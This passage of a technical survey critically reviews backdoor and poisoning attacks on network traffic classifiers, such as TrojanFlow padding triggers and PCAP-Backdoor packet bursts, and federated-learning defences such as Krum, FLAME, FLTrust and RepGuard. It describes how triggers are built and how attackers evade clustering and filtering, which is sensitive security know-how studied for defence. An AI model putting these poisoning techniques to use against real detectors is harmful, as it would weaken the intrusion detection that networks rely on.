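A fixed trigger gives a defender one pattern to look for. *TrojanFlow* (Ning, Xin and Wu, 2022) instead trains a neural network, the generator, to produce a new trigger for every flow. The attacker also trains the traffic classifier and supplies it to the victim, for example through a public collection of models. The victim checks the classifier's accuracy but does not see the training.

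The classifier reads the sizes of 256 consecutive packets. The generator receives these sizes and those of the preceding 256 packets, and determines how many bytes to add to each packet. It cannot shrink a packet, because that would lose data, and it cannot enlarge one beyond 1,514 bytes, the usual limit on an Ethernet link. The sender adds the extra bytes as dummy data, which the receiver discards.

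The researchers train the two networks in alternation. In each step, the classifier learns from normal flows with correct labels and from triggered flows with the target label. The researchers then hold the classifier fixed and adjust the generator to reduce

classification loss + λ × size of the trigger,

where λ sets the penalty for adding bytes. Over many steps, the generator finds small changes that the classifier can recognise, and the classifier becomes more sensitive to them. The researchers also train on randomly chosen segments of each flow, because the victim might start recording at any point.

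They tested the attack on ten applications from ISCXVPN2016, the VPN dataset that Mun and Lee used for FLIC, and poisoned 20% of the data from classes other than the target. The attack success rate was 99.6% for a convolutional network and 99.8% for a recurrent one, while accuracy on normal flows was about 98%. Most packets grew by one byte or not at all, so total traffic grew by only 0.02%. A fixed trigger adapted from image attacks increased traffic by 9.2% and succeeded only about 12% of the time. Another, shaped like a wave, increased traffic by 40.6% and succeeded on 62.1% of flows at best.

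A one-byte change is unlikely to fool a clean model this consistently, so the results probably reflect a backdoor. However, the test data may have been too similar to the training data. The researchers cut 10,000 samples of 256 packets from only 200,032 packets, so the average packet appears in about 13 samples. If they divided the samples at random, many test samples contained packets from the training set. In all six tests with packet sizes, the attack success rates for a second task, detecting VPN traffic, are identical to those for application recognition, which suggests a copying error.

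The trigger would also be harder to use in live traffic than its size suggests. The generator needs the sizes of all 256 packets before it can calculate how much to add to the first, so the sender has to plan or delay the flow. The sender and receiver must also cooperate, which suits malware and its operator's server but not a connection to an ordinary website. The researchers also attacked a classifier that reads encrypted bytes, with a success rate of 99.8%. This trigger is even harder to use because the receiver cannot decrypt the altered bytes without first undoing the change.

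Ning and colleagues tried five methods of detecting backdoored models, all of which detected the fixed trigger adapted from images but not TrojanFlow. Most of these methods try to reconstruct a single pattern that sends many inputs to the same class, and TrojanFlow has no such pattern. Retraining the model on a tenth of the clean data reduced the attack's success by only 5%. Removing neurons that clean data rarely activated lowered accuracy on normal traffic about as much as it weakened the backdoor.

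Padding can also serve as a simpler trigger. In *Backdoor Poisoning of Encrypted Traffic Classifiers* (2022), Holodnak, Brown and colleagues used it to poison individual packets, according to *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*. Encryption does not prevent this, because padding changes a packet's length. Chathoth and Lee object that the attack assumes access to the feature-extraction software, which an outsider would rarely have.

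### Adding packets from one device

PCAP-Backdoor, named after the file format for recorded packets, assumes the attacker has much less access. The attacker controls one device and can send packets, but cannot alter the feature extraction, the labels or the training. The device contributes only benign traffic, and the victim collects examples of attacks from trusted sources. Unlike the TrojanFlow attacker, this attacker knows which features the model uses but nothing about its architecture.

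The trigger is a short burst of extra packets. The detector uses 115 features from Kitsune, an intrusion detector that maintains running statistics on the traffic from each address and between each pair of addresses. Because some statistics cover everything a device sends, extra packets to one destination can change the features of its packets to another. The attacker can therefore send the burst to a machine of their choosing, which partly avoids the problem that the other endpoint controls half the features.

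Chathoth and Lee tested the attack on traffic from an industrial control system and from nine smart devices. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the success rate was between 72% and 98% in every test except the one for Mirai, where it was 39%, probably because each device contributed few packets. The success rate rose when the attacker used more devices or shortened the delays within the burst. The trigger also worked on attack traffic from devices other than the poisoned one, so an attacker does not need a compromised device of every type.

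The abstract says that poisoning 1% or less of the data is enough, but the evidence for this is limited. The main results all use 2%, and several of the other experiments report combined results for rates from 0.5% to 10%. The comparison with label flipping is also uneven. Label flipping needed false labels on 15% to 80% of the data, but the researchers required it to succeed every time and did not require this of their own attack. Label flipping also has a different goal, which is to disguise attack traffic that carries no trigger.

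Chathoth and Lee do not report testing the triggered traffic on an unpoisoned model. The burst changes the statistics that the detector relies on, so it might disguise some attacks even without a backdoor. Larger bursts, which worked better, would then disguise more. Chathoth and Lee also inserted the packets into existing recordings. Wireshark gave no warnings, which shows that the result looks plausible, but not that the devices would have behaved the same way if they had sent the bursts themselves.

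The defence tested was activation clustering, which groups inputs by the values in the network's last hidden layer. It assumes that triggered inputs produce different values there from truly benign inputs, even though the network classifies both as benign, and so form their own group. In the test, the triggered attacks were spread over both groups. The data also separated better into three groups (a score of 0.73) than into two (0.62), so it did not divide naturally into benign and triggered traffic.

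### Cleaning the training data

Severi and colleagues designed their 2024 defence for the clean-label attack on Neris. Such an attacker can poison only benign examples and has to use influential features, so the defender ranks the features with a decision tree, keeps the top four, and sorts the benign examples into clusters with similar values. Poisoned examples share the trigger's values, so they tend to fall into a few small clusters.

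The defender does not know which clusters these are, but assumes that the largest one is clean. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the largest benign cluster and all the malicious examples.
2. Measure the model's loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, on each remaining cluster.
3. Add the clusters with the lowest loss, 5% of the total at a time, and train again.
4. Stop at 80% of the clusters, then discard or alter the rest.

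The poisoned clusters usually come last because a clean model classifies their examples, which are labeled benign, as malicious. This is also evidence that the full trigger is a real backdoor. The trigger makes a clean model more likely to classify traffic as malicious, so it could not work by evasion.

Discarding the remaining clusters reduced the full trigger's success rate from 51–88% to 0–6.45%, while the gradient boosting model still had an F1 score of 86–97%. The alternative, patching, keeps the suspicious examples but replaces their most influential values with values from clean examples. It preserved more of the model's accuracy in some cases, but attacks still succeeded up to 11% of the time.

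The defence is much less effective against generated triggers. Between 31% and 65% of the examples poisoned with them got into the training set, because they resemble benign traffic and cluster less neatly. Filtering also harms neural networks, whose F1 score afterwards was only 46% to 65%. A less strict rule, which removes only clusters with an unusual change in loss, kept the gradient boosting model's F1 near 97%. But the full trigger still succeeded 30% to 53% of the time under this rule when at least 0.5% of the data was poisoned. The researchers add that an attacker who knows the defence could include some unimportant features in the trigger to scatter the poisoned examples, though the trigger would probably succeed less often.

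They also tested Selective Amnesia, which trains a neural network on wrong labels until it forgets its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with clean data. A clean set equal to 5% of the training data reduced attack success from about 65% to 30%, but a set of 1% was too small to prevent the attack. Clean data is expensive in network security because an expert has to check it.

### Removing the trigger's path through the network

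Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, repair the finished model without retraining it. Their method works on networks whose hidden nodes output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. For any one flow, the nodes that output zero drop out, and what remains of the network is a weighted sum of the features. The contribution of feature j to the prediction for flow i is

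φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ × xᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the feature's value and βᵢⱼ its weight in that sum. If a trigger controls the prediction, the same feature should make a large and similar contribution in every triggered flow.

The researchers therefore take the flows that the model classifies as benign, cluster them by these contributions, and look for the features that differ most between clusters. An analyst has to decide whether the difference is suspicious. If it is, a program deletes the connections that the triggered flows commonly use between those features and the first hidden layer.

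They tested this on simulated attacks against a small company's network. Their trigger was an unusual time-to-live, a number in each packet that every router on the path reduces by one. The highest value in a normal flow was between 62 and 64, and the trigger set it to 66. They put the trigger in 1% of the data and relabeled the malicious flows in that 1% as benign, so this was not a clean-label attack.

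The backdoored model recognised only 5.19% of malicious flows with the trigger. After the repair it recognised 90.91%, the same share as for malicious flows without a trigger. For a second trigger, which also set the lowest time-to-live to 61, the repair raised the share from 0% to 90.48%. Accuracy on normal traffic barely changed in either test.

This trigger was fairly easy to find because 66 never occurred in the original data. The two-feature trigger produced less distinct clusters, and the researchers suspect that their method is weaker when a trigger uses several features. They also need an analyst's judgement to tell a backdoor from an accidental quirk of the dataset.

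The trigger is more realistic than most feature-space triggers because senders can choose the initial time-to-live, but the researchers edited flow records instead of packets. In a flow with one packet, the highest and lowest time-to-live values must be equal, so changing only the highest creates an impossible record.

### What carries over to federated training

The constraints on packets are the same however the victim trains the model. A device that can send a burst or a padded packet to one company's detector can also send it to a federated one. But the trigger may look different at each client. Congestion changes the gaps between packets, and a time-to-live of 66 at one sensor could be 63 at a sensor three routers farther from the device.

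The poisoning rates are much harder to transfer to federated training. If ten clients have equal amounts of data, one of them must poison 5% of its own flows to poison 0.5% of the federation's. A compromised device behind one of 100 equal gateways could not reach PCAP-Backdoor's 2% poisoning rate even if it poisoned all of that gateway's traffic. These figures are only a rough guide, because FedAvg combines parameters instead of data.

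Unlike the clean-label attackers, a malicious client can choose its own labels and enlarge its update. It also receives the global model every round, and could use it to estimate influential features or retrain a generator like TrojanFlow's. The clean-label results therefore probably understate what a malicious client could do with the same number of flows. They are closer to what a compromised device behind an honest gateway could do.

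Model type also matters, because the Neris results in the table are for gradient boosting, whose trees FedAvg cannot average. TrojanFlow attacks neural networks, but its attacker controls all of the training. Its backdoor survived retraining on clean data, which suggests that it might also survive some rounds of training by honest clients, though the retraining used a low learning rate and did not average in other clients' models.

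The defences transfer less well to federated training than the attacks do. A federated server has no traffic to cluster, and a malicious client would not clean its own data. An honest gateway could filter traffic from a compromised device, but this might greatly reduce accuracy if the gateway trains a neural network, as happened in the Neris tests. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs data containing the trigger, which may be unavailable in a federation. An honest client could collect such data from triggered attacks, but only after the model had let them through.

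## Comparisons of defences on traffic data

Because a federated server never sees its clients' traffic, most defences work on the models that clients return. They either combine the models in a way that limits the effect of unusual values or leave some models out. A few newer defences also try to check what the client did.

### Median and trimmed mean

Under plain averaging, one client can move the result as far as it likes. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two replacements that the server applies to each parameter separately. (Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all.)

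Suppose six clients return 0.27, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.34 and 2.30 for one parameter, and the last client is malicious. The average is 0.635. The median is 0.305, halfway between the two middle values. For a trimmed mean, the server drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end here gives 0.31. The median and the trimmed mean are both close to 0.302, the average of the five honest clients.

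The median works only if most clients are honest. With the trimmed mean, the server has to guess the share of malicious clients in advance, because it must drop at least that share of values at each end. Neither method uses the flow counts that clients report, so a client gains nothing by exaggerating its count.

Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean on images of handwritten digits, divided at random among 40 machines. Five percent of the machines mislabelled their images, with 0 as 9, 1 as 8 and so on. A simple linear classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with averaging, but was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

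These methods limit the attackers' influence without removing it. For a simple class of learning problems, Yin and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the error below the order of

α ÷ √s + 1 ÷ √(s × m),

where α is the malicious share of the clients, m the number of clients and s the number of examples each one holds. Adding clients shrinks the second term but not the first. The remaining influence may be harmless to overall accuracy, but an attacker planting a backdoor wants accuracy to stay high anyway.

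The analysis also assumes that every client's data come from the same distribution, which is rarely true of traffic. In the earlier example, only the student residence has Discord flows. If the residence returns 0.9 for a parameter of the Discord output and five other clients return about −0.2, the median is about −0.2, so the residence has no effect on that parameter.

### Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single attacker who knows the other clients' updates can force any weighted average to any value. Their proof uses essentially the same calculation as model replacement. Their alternative, Krum, selects one client's entire update and discards the others.

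The server gives each client a score,

score(i) = Σⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²,

where Vᵢ is client i's update and the sum runs over only the n − f − 2 updates closest to it. Here n is the number of clients and f the number of attackers the server wants to withstand. The client with the lowest score wins. In the example with six clients and f = 1, each client is compared with its three nearest neighbours. The client that returned 0.29 has the lowest score, 0.0009, while the attacker's is about 11.8.

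Ignoring distant updates is important because, if the server added up the distances to all the clients, two attackers could work together to get a malicious update selected. One would send an extreme update that moves the centre of the whole group, and the other would send an update exactly at the new centre.

The guarantee requires

2f + 2 < n.

Krum can withstand up to 48 attackers among 100 clients, but only one among six. It also requires the honest clients' updates to be independent draws from one distribution, with fairly little random variation. This assumption fails when clients have different traffic, and malicious clients that all train towards the same false label may then resemble one another more closely than the honest clients do.

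Selecting one client's update also discards what the other clients learned. Multi-Krum discards less by averaging several of the best-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a slightly different version that tolerates any number of attackers below half of the clients, although the guarantee weakens as the number approaches half.

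### How FLAME combines three defences

In the DÏoT experiments, lightly poisoned models evaded both k-means clustering and a combination of clipping and noise. *FLAME* combines improved versions of these defences so that each handles attacks the others miss.

The server first measures the angle between every pair of client models, treating each model as a long list of numbers that points in some direction. Enlarging an update does not help an attacker, because it does not bring the update's direction closer to the honest ones. The HDBSCAN clustering algorithm then looks for one dense group containing more than half of the clients, and the server discards every model outside it. K-means, by contrast, always makes a fixed number of groups, so an attacker can defeat it by having some clients send random models. The random models form one group, and the backdoored models end up in the other with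 the honest ones.

Next, the server limits the size of the remaining changes. If G is the previous global model, W a client's model, e the distance between them and S the median of these distances over all clients, the server uses

G + (W − G) × min(1, S ÷ e).

For example, if the median distance is 2 and a client's model is 10 away, the server keeps only a fifth of that client's change. The limit falls as training converges and honest clients' changes become smaller. As long as most clients are honest, attackers cannot push the median outside the range of the honest clients' distances.

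Finally, the server averages the models with equal weights and adds random noise in proportion to S, to remove any backdoor that remains in models that look almost benign. *FLAME* includes a proof that enough noise removes a backdoor, but part of the argument applies only to linear models, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

### FLAME on text, images and traffic

The researchers compared FLAME with earlier defences on three tasks: predicting the next word in Reddit posts, classifying CIFAR-10 images, and detecting intrusions with DÏoT's models and Mirai recordings. The attackers used a form of model replacement in which they trained their models to avoid looking unusual. Each table cell gives the backdoor's success rate, then main-task accuracy, both in percent.

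| Defence | Text | Images | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 22.7 | – / 92.2 | – / 100 |
| None | 100 / 22.6 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Krum | 100 / 9.6 | 100 / 56.7 | 100 / 84.0 |
| K-means clustering | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 96.6 |
| Clipping and noise | 14.0 / 18.9 | 0 / 78.9 | 14.8 / 82.3 |
| Median | 0 / 22.0 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 87.7 |
| FLAME | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 99.8 |

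FLAME was the only method that stopped the backdoor on all three tasks with almost no loss of accuracy. Krum did worse than no defence because the update it selected came from a malicious client. The median stopped every backdoor but greatly reduced accuracy on images. Its success against the backdoors is surprising because *FLAME* argues that stealthy models can get past the median.

Main-task accuracy on traffic data counts only benign samples. The median defence scored 87.7%, so 12.3% of benign samples caused false alarms, compared with 0.2% for FLAME. FLAME also stopped all 13 types of Mirai behaviour across 24 device types.

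Another traffic experiment, with 40 malicious clients out of 100, shows why the researchers did not rely on noise alone. Without clustering and clipping, the noise that completely removed the backdoor reduced main-task accuracy to 54.2%. With both, a tenth as much noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%. However, with clustering added, the backdoor disappeared even at the lowest noise level, so this experiment does not show that the noise helped.

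A test against an attacker who knew about the clustering is better evidence that the other steps help. Of 200 clients, 80 were malicious, and each poisoned a random share of its training data, between 5% and 20%, so that its model would blend in with the honest ones. With clustering alone, none of the rejected models was malicious, and the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time. The full system reduced this to 0%, even though about two thirds of the models it accepted were malicious.

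This result is much better than what clipping and noise achieved in the original DÏoT attack. The difference may be partly because the attackers poisoned less data, about an eighth of each malicious client's on average. If so, they had to weaken their backdoor to evade the clustering.

FLAME still needs an honest majority. It failed on all three tasks when more than half of the clients were malicious, because the dense group it looks for was then mostly malicious.

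The traffic results are less general than the image results in two ways. First, the researchers varied how much data differed between clients in the image experiments but not in the traffic experiments, where they considered the existing differences natural. On the most uneven image split, FLAME no longer identified the poisoned models but still blocked the backdoor, with accuracy at 91.0%. Second, the simulated homes are unusually similar, as in the original DÏoT attack.

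The traffic test, like that attack, uses no added trigger, so it does not show whether FLAME would stop a classifier from learning a padded packet or a burst of connections as a trigger.

### SHeRAA-FL's checks on the client

Ariffin et al. built their defence, SHeRAA-FL, specifically for traffic classification. It combines the fingerprint checks described earlier with a choice of aggregation methods. The checks are a form of remote attestation, in which a device measures the software it is running, signs the result with a key that its hardware protects, and sends it to a verifier (*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, 2025).

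SHeRAA-FL groups the clients by organisation, so two gateways on one university campus belong to the same group. Before training, the server gives each client a trust score:

- 15 points if its training program matches the approved fingerprint
- 5 points if it has the fewest running processes or open ports in its group
- 5 points if its data contain no suspected backdoor
- 10 points if its test model has the highest F1 score in the group, or 5 if the F1 score is above 60%

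The client with the highest score combines its group's models, and the server then averages the models from all the groups. A client whose program has changed must either leave or upload its data to the group's aggregator, so that a trusted client can train on them. The data stay within the organisation, which is a sensible compromise if its members already share an administrator.

In the second round, the group's aggregator tries FedAvg, reduced weights for suspect clients, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum, and keeps whichever gives the most accurate model. If any clients have trust scores below the median score, they share 20% of the weight and the others share 80%.

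Choosing a defence by model accuracy makes sense against label flipping but not against a backdoor. In the study's backdoor test with four attackers, the trimmed mean gave the most accurate model, but the backdoor still succeeded in two out of five attempts.

The experiment did not test the hardware protection, because Ariffin et al. ran the server and all six clients on one computer and simulated the security chip in software. They also acknowledge that such a chip protects stored data but not data the processor is using. An attacker who alters the program in memory after the check might therefore escape notice. A trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that runs code in isolation, would protect against this, but fewer devices have one.

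### The backdoor experiment

The experiment used packets from ten applications in ISCXVPN2016, divided unevenly among the six clients. Each malicious client replaced 20,000 packets with ones containing the trigger and labelled them as email. These packets made up about 4% of all the training data with one attacker and 17% with four. At test time, the attacker wanted the model to classify Facebook audio packets containing the trigger as email.

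Ariffin et al. repeated each attack five times, with three rounds of training each time, and counted the successes. In the "reduced weights" method, the server had the identities of the malicious clients in advance and gave those clients less weight.

| Method | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers | Accuracy with 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 90.87% |
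| Reduced weights | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 91.12% |
| Median | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 90.99% |
| Trimmed mean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 91.48% |
| Krum | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% | 90.02% |
| Multi-Krum | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 90.16% |
| SHeRAA-FL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.78% |

SHeRAA-FL blocked the backdoor in all 20 attempts, and accuracy stayed near 90%. The study also reports that, on CIFAR-10 images with four malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was 0% against SHeRAA-FL and 80% against each of the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

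### Why the zero is weak evidence

With five attempts, each success adds 20 percentage points, so Krum's 80% and FedAvg's 60% differ by a single attempt. With four attackers, the backdoor succeeded three times against FedAvg and never against SHeRAA-FL. If the two methods were equally good and three of the ten attempts succeeded, all three successes would be against FedAvg one time in twelve. A defence that let the backdoor through 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of blocking all five attempts. In PeerJ's *Review History* (2025), one reviewer objected that the first version lacked variances and confidence intervals, and the published backdoor results still have neither.

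The comparison also tests the older methods in situations they were not designed for. Ariffin et al. say that Krum assumes that less than a third of the clients are malicious. Blanchard and colleagues' condition allows a larger share of attackers in large federations, but with six clients both rules allow only one. No attacks succeeded against Krum with one or two attackers. Four attackers are a majority, which also defeats the median. Krum's designers would expect its high failure rate with four attackers, since the update closest to its neighbours is then likely to be malicious.

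Even with one attacker, the trimmed mean may not have removed any values. Ariffin et al. set it to drop 10% of the values at each end, which is 0.6 of a client. If the program rounded this down to zero, it computed an ordinary average. The difference between the trimmed mean's 40% and FedAvg's 60% would then be due to chance or to how the two methods weight clients.

The trigger is a more serious problem. It appears to overwrite all 740 bytes of the input, which would make it an extreme form of feature-space trigger. A triggered Facebook audio packet is then identical to a triggered Netflix packet, and neither could carry audio or video. The model has to memorise only one input and its label. It will also give the same output every time it sees that input, so each trained model can provide only one success or failure, however many packets the researchers test.

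It is also the easiest trigger for SHeRAA-FL to find. Before training, the program on each client checks for repeated rows and removes them if there are too many. The attack adds 20,000 identical rows per malicious client, so this check can delete the poison. Ariffin et al. credit the removal of recurring patterns for the result, and they report no test without this step. The duplicate check alone may therefore explain the zero, with no contribution from the trust scores, the grouping or the choice of aggregation method.

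GABAttack and TrojanFlow both leave the poisoned flows different from one another, so a search for exact duplicates would probably miss them.

The label-flipping tests are more informative about the rest of the system, because flipped labels do not create repeated packets. When four of the six clients flipped all their labels, SHeRAA-FL's accuracy was 86.44%, compared with 4.72% for FedAvg and 0.36% for Krum. With three attackers it was 89.37%, barely ahead of Multi-Krum's 89.05%. SHeRAA-FL can tolerate a malicious majority because it evaluates the clients' models on labelled test data, which the median and Krum do not use. The operator therefore needs trustworthy labelled traffic. Without an attack, the extra checks increased training time by about 25% and memory use by 19%.

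### Sentinel-Flow and an attack that ruins accuracy

Testing each model's behaviour is also the main idea of Sentinel-Flow, which Zago, de Mendonça and colleagues (2026), in *Resiliência de NIDS Federados em SDN via Atestação Comportamental*, designed for federated intrusion detectors. It relies on a software-defined network, in which a central controller directs the network's devices. In every round, the controller sends 100 known malicious flows, called canary flows, to each client's model, which runs in a trusted execution environment. The trust score is

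(canary flows that the model detects) ÷ 100.

The server averages only the models that score at least 0.6, and keeps the previous global model if none of them does.

The study ran its simulation on CICIDS2017 data, divided unevenly among 10 to 40 clients, five of which were malicious. The malicious clients labelled intrusions as benign and enlarged their updates. The study calls this clean-label poisoning, but it is label flipping combined with scaling, because the attackers change the labels.

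| Condition | Accuracy | "Attack success" |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.6% | 7.2% |
| Attack, plain FedAvg | 53.27% | 100% |
| Attack, Sentinel-Flow | 94.29% | 6.69% |

Sentinel-Flow cut attack success from 100% to 6.69%, where "attack success" means the share of all malicious flows that the model classifies as benign. The detector already missed 7.2% of malicious flows without an attacker, so Sentinel-Flow restored the normal error rate. That is a good result against this attack, but it doesn't show whether Sentinel-Flow works against backdoors, because the attack uses no trigger.

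The attacked model had probably learned to label every flow benign. If so, its accuracy of 53.27% is the share of benign flows in the test data. The same assumption implies that false alarms fell from about 19% of benign flows without an attack to about 5% with Sentinel-Flow. It is unclear why a filter that checks only for missed attacks would reduce false alarms, so the gain in accuracy over the attack-free model may come from something else, such as a difference between the runs.

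An attack that wrecks accuracy is a fair test of protection against sabotage but not against backdoors, because it produces exactly the symptom that the canary flows measure. A model that misses every intrusion scores zero and is easy to reject, but a backdoored model could detect all the canary flows because none of them carries the attacker's trigger. A model without a backdoor can also call a canary flow benign, so this mistake does not prove the presence of a backdoor, contrary to what Zago and colleagues argue.

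A model that had learned to accept one malware family, as in the DÏoT attack, could still pass the 60% threshold by detecting the others. An honest client that had seen few attacks might score below the threshold and be excluded. Zago and colleagues chose a fairly low threshold to avoid this. Their canary flows also came from the same dataset as the training flows, which makes the test easier for honest clients than it would be on a real network.

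Unless secure aggregation hid the individual models, the server could also run the canary flows through the models it receives, and clients would need no special hardware. Zago and colleagues object that testing at the server depends on how representative the server's data are, but their 100 canary flows have the same limitation. The paper leaves to future work a comparison with Krum and the median, and measurements of the trusted hardware's overhead on real devices.

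## A stricter test of defences in federated intrusion detection

Sentinel-Flow's canary flows would be a much stronger check if the server added the attacker's trigger to them, but a real defender rarely knows the trigger. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid measured how much knowing the trigger helps. They also retested several defences for federated intrusion detectors after removing five errors that can make a defence look better than it is. They acknowledge that an earlier version of their experiments had such errors.

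Weak tests of federated defences are common. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers and found that about 40% used only simple attacks, such as label flipping. About half gave every client data from the same distribution, which makes defence easier.

### Five errors and their remedies

**Scaling with test data.** Researchers usually standardise each feature before training:

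z = (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

If researchers calculate the mean and standard deviation from the whole dataset, the test flows influence the numbers the model trains on. Tusar and Sazid calculate both from the training flows alone. A real federation would also need a way to calculate them without pooling its traffic.

Many defences give the server a small set of trusted, labelled flows, called the root dataset, for judging the clients' models. If these flows come from the clients' own training data, honest clients have already trained on them, so their models look more trustworthy than they should. The stricter test therefore used a root dataset of at least 1,024 flows that no client had. These flows still came from the same recordings as the clients' flows, so they probably resembled the clients' traffic more closely than a real operator's trusted data would.

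A random seed fixes the chance elements of an experiment, such as the model's starting parameters. A defence can do well with one seed and badly with another, so a single seed is not enough to judge it. Tusar and Sazid ran every configuration with six seeds and compared the defences seed by seed.

Differentially private training is meant to limit each flow's influence on the model, but some studies limit only the average influence of a batch of flows, so a single unusual flow can still dominate the batch. They also add noise without reporting ε, which measures how strong the privacy guarantee is. Tusar and Sazid limit each flow's influence separately and add up the privacy loss over all of training.

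Some filters test each client's model on flows that carry the attacker's exact trigger. Tusar and Sazid ran such a filter solely to measure the best result a defence could achieve.

### How FLTrust uses trusted data

The main existing defence in the comparison was FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *FLTrust*. In each round, the server trains its own copy of the global model on the root dataset and compares the clients' changes with its own. A client's trust score is

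tᵢ = max(0, cos θᵢ),

where θᵢ is the angle between the client's change and the server's. A change in exactly the same direction scores 1, and one at a right angle or more scores 0. The server then rescales every client's change to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score.

Suppose the server's change has length 2, an honest client's change scores 0.8, and a malicious client's change, of length 20, scores 0.6. The server shrinks the malicious change to length 2, so the attacker gains nothing by enlarging it. But the attacker still gets 43% of the weight (0.6 ÷ 1.4). A backdoor attacker could easily score this high, because a malicious client that also trains on ordinary traffic will move the model in broadly the right direction.

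In FLTrust's original tests on images and on activity data from phone sensors, backdoors succeeded at most 3% of the time when a fifth of the clients were malicious. The activity data resemble flow statistics. Each example has 561 numbers, and the backdoor trigger set every twentieth number to zero. This backdoor succeeded 81% of the time against FedAvg and 1% against FLTrust.

Cao and colleagues also removed the root examples from the clients' data, so their results do not depend on that error. However, the root dataset has to resemble the clients' data. When 80% of the root dataset came from one CIFAR-10 class, the model was wrong 90% of the time even without an attack.

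### RepGuard

RepGuard is Tusar and Sazid's own method. It judges how a client's model behaves on the root dataset instead of the direction of its change. The score is a weighted sum of three measures:

- how closely the values in the model's last hidden layer, averaged for each class, match those of a model the server trained
- how closely its outputs match that model's outputs
- how accurately it labels the root flows

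If the server expects at most f of the N clients to be malicious, it keeps the N − 2f clients with the highest scores. With ten clients and f = 2, it keeps six and discards four, at least two of them honest. The server then averages the remaining clients' changes and mixes in its own, a step called root anchoring. When Cao and colleagues tried adding the server's change to FLTrust's average, one attack raised the error on handwritten digits to 94%. Their root dataset had only 100 examples, a tenth as many as RepGuard's.

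The RepGuard-Weibull variant also fits a Weibull distribution to the scores to identify unusually low ones, an idea related to *WeiDetect*. A second variant, RepGuard+, combines optional components that the paper does not specify. No version of RepGuard tests a model on triggered traffic, and neither does Sentinel-Flow.

### The attack and the main results

The simulated federation had ten clients with uneven shares of the data, and normally up to two were malicious. The malicious clients added a fixed amount to the first few features of some flows and labelled those flows benign. They also used sign flipping, which means reversing their changes to the model to make it less accurate. The classifier was a small neural network with two hidden layers.

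The harsh setting used a trigger of size 5 and five training rounds with privacy noise, while the moderate setting used a trigger of size 1 and three rounds without noise. The table gives results for the size-5 trigger on three public intrusion datasets. Each cell shows macro-F1, then the attack success rate.

| Method | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | NF-ToN-IoT | NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.296 / 95% | not given / 33% | 0.123 / 99.9% |
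| FLTrust | 0.626 / 93% | 0.299 / about 100% | 0.171 / 58.6% |
| RepGuard | 0.683 / 97% | 0.349 / about 100% | 0.179 / 57.0% |
| RepGuard+ | 0.681 / 96% | 0.370 / about 100% | 0.212 / 40.0% |

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the defences more than doubled macro-F1 but did nothing to stop the backdoor. They probably limited the damage from sign flipping, which is easy to recognise because it pushes the model in the wrong direction. RepGuard's lead over FLTrust in macro-F1 had a p-value of 0.040, which is fairly weak evidence given the number of comparisons in the study. Tusar and Sazid list Krum and the trimmed mean as baselines but give no figures for either, so their claim that these methods fail against strong backdoors is unsupported here.

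FLTrust's 93% is much higher than the 3% in the original tests by Cao and colleagues. One likely reason is that the attackers in those tests multiplied their changes by the number of clients, which FLTrust's rescaling undoes. Training in those tests also lasted at least 1,000 rounds, with each client taking one small step per round.

Training a federation for three or five rounds also shows little about whether a backdoor would last. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) makes two criticisms that apply here: a single success rate at the end of training is not enough, and experiments with many attackers who take part in every round can overstate the risk.

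### Larger triggers defeat every defence

Tusar and Sazid then varied the size of the trigger on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and kept everything else the same. At size 0.5, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with FedAvg, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. At size 2 and above, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time with all three.

Trigger sizes are in standard deviations of each feature. If the average packet length has a standard deviation of 300 bytes, a trigger of size 0.5 adds 150 bytes, and one of size 5 adds 1,500 bytes, about the most that an Ethernet packet can carry. Few real flows could have an average that large. Even size 0.5 can be a big change for an ordinary connection, because a few enormous flows can make the standard deviation of a feature such as total bytes much larger than the feature's typical value.

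Tusar and Sazid conclude that the defences make an attack harder by forcing the attacker to use larger triggers, which are easier to detect. That is reasonable, but something still has to check for those triggers. The server cannot, so the check would have to run where the detector does, for example on a gateway that flags impossible feature values.

Without a test on an unpoisoned model, it is also unclear how much of the near-100% success rate comes from evasion, which no method of combining the clients' models could prevent.

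These are feature-space triggers, and the attack changes the first few features regardless of what they represent. If one of them is the protocol number, adding half a standard deviation will usually give a number that no protocol has. An attacker limited to real packets might be unable to reach size 2 in the features that matter, or might find a pattern that works at a smaller size. An operator therefore cannot infer from the defences' failure at size 2 how much padding, or how many extra packets, an attacker would need.

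### What knowing the trigger is worth

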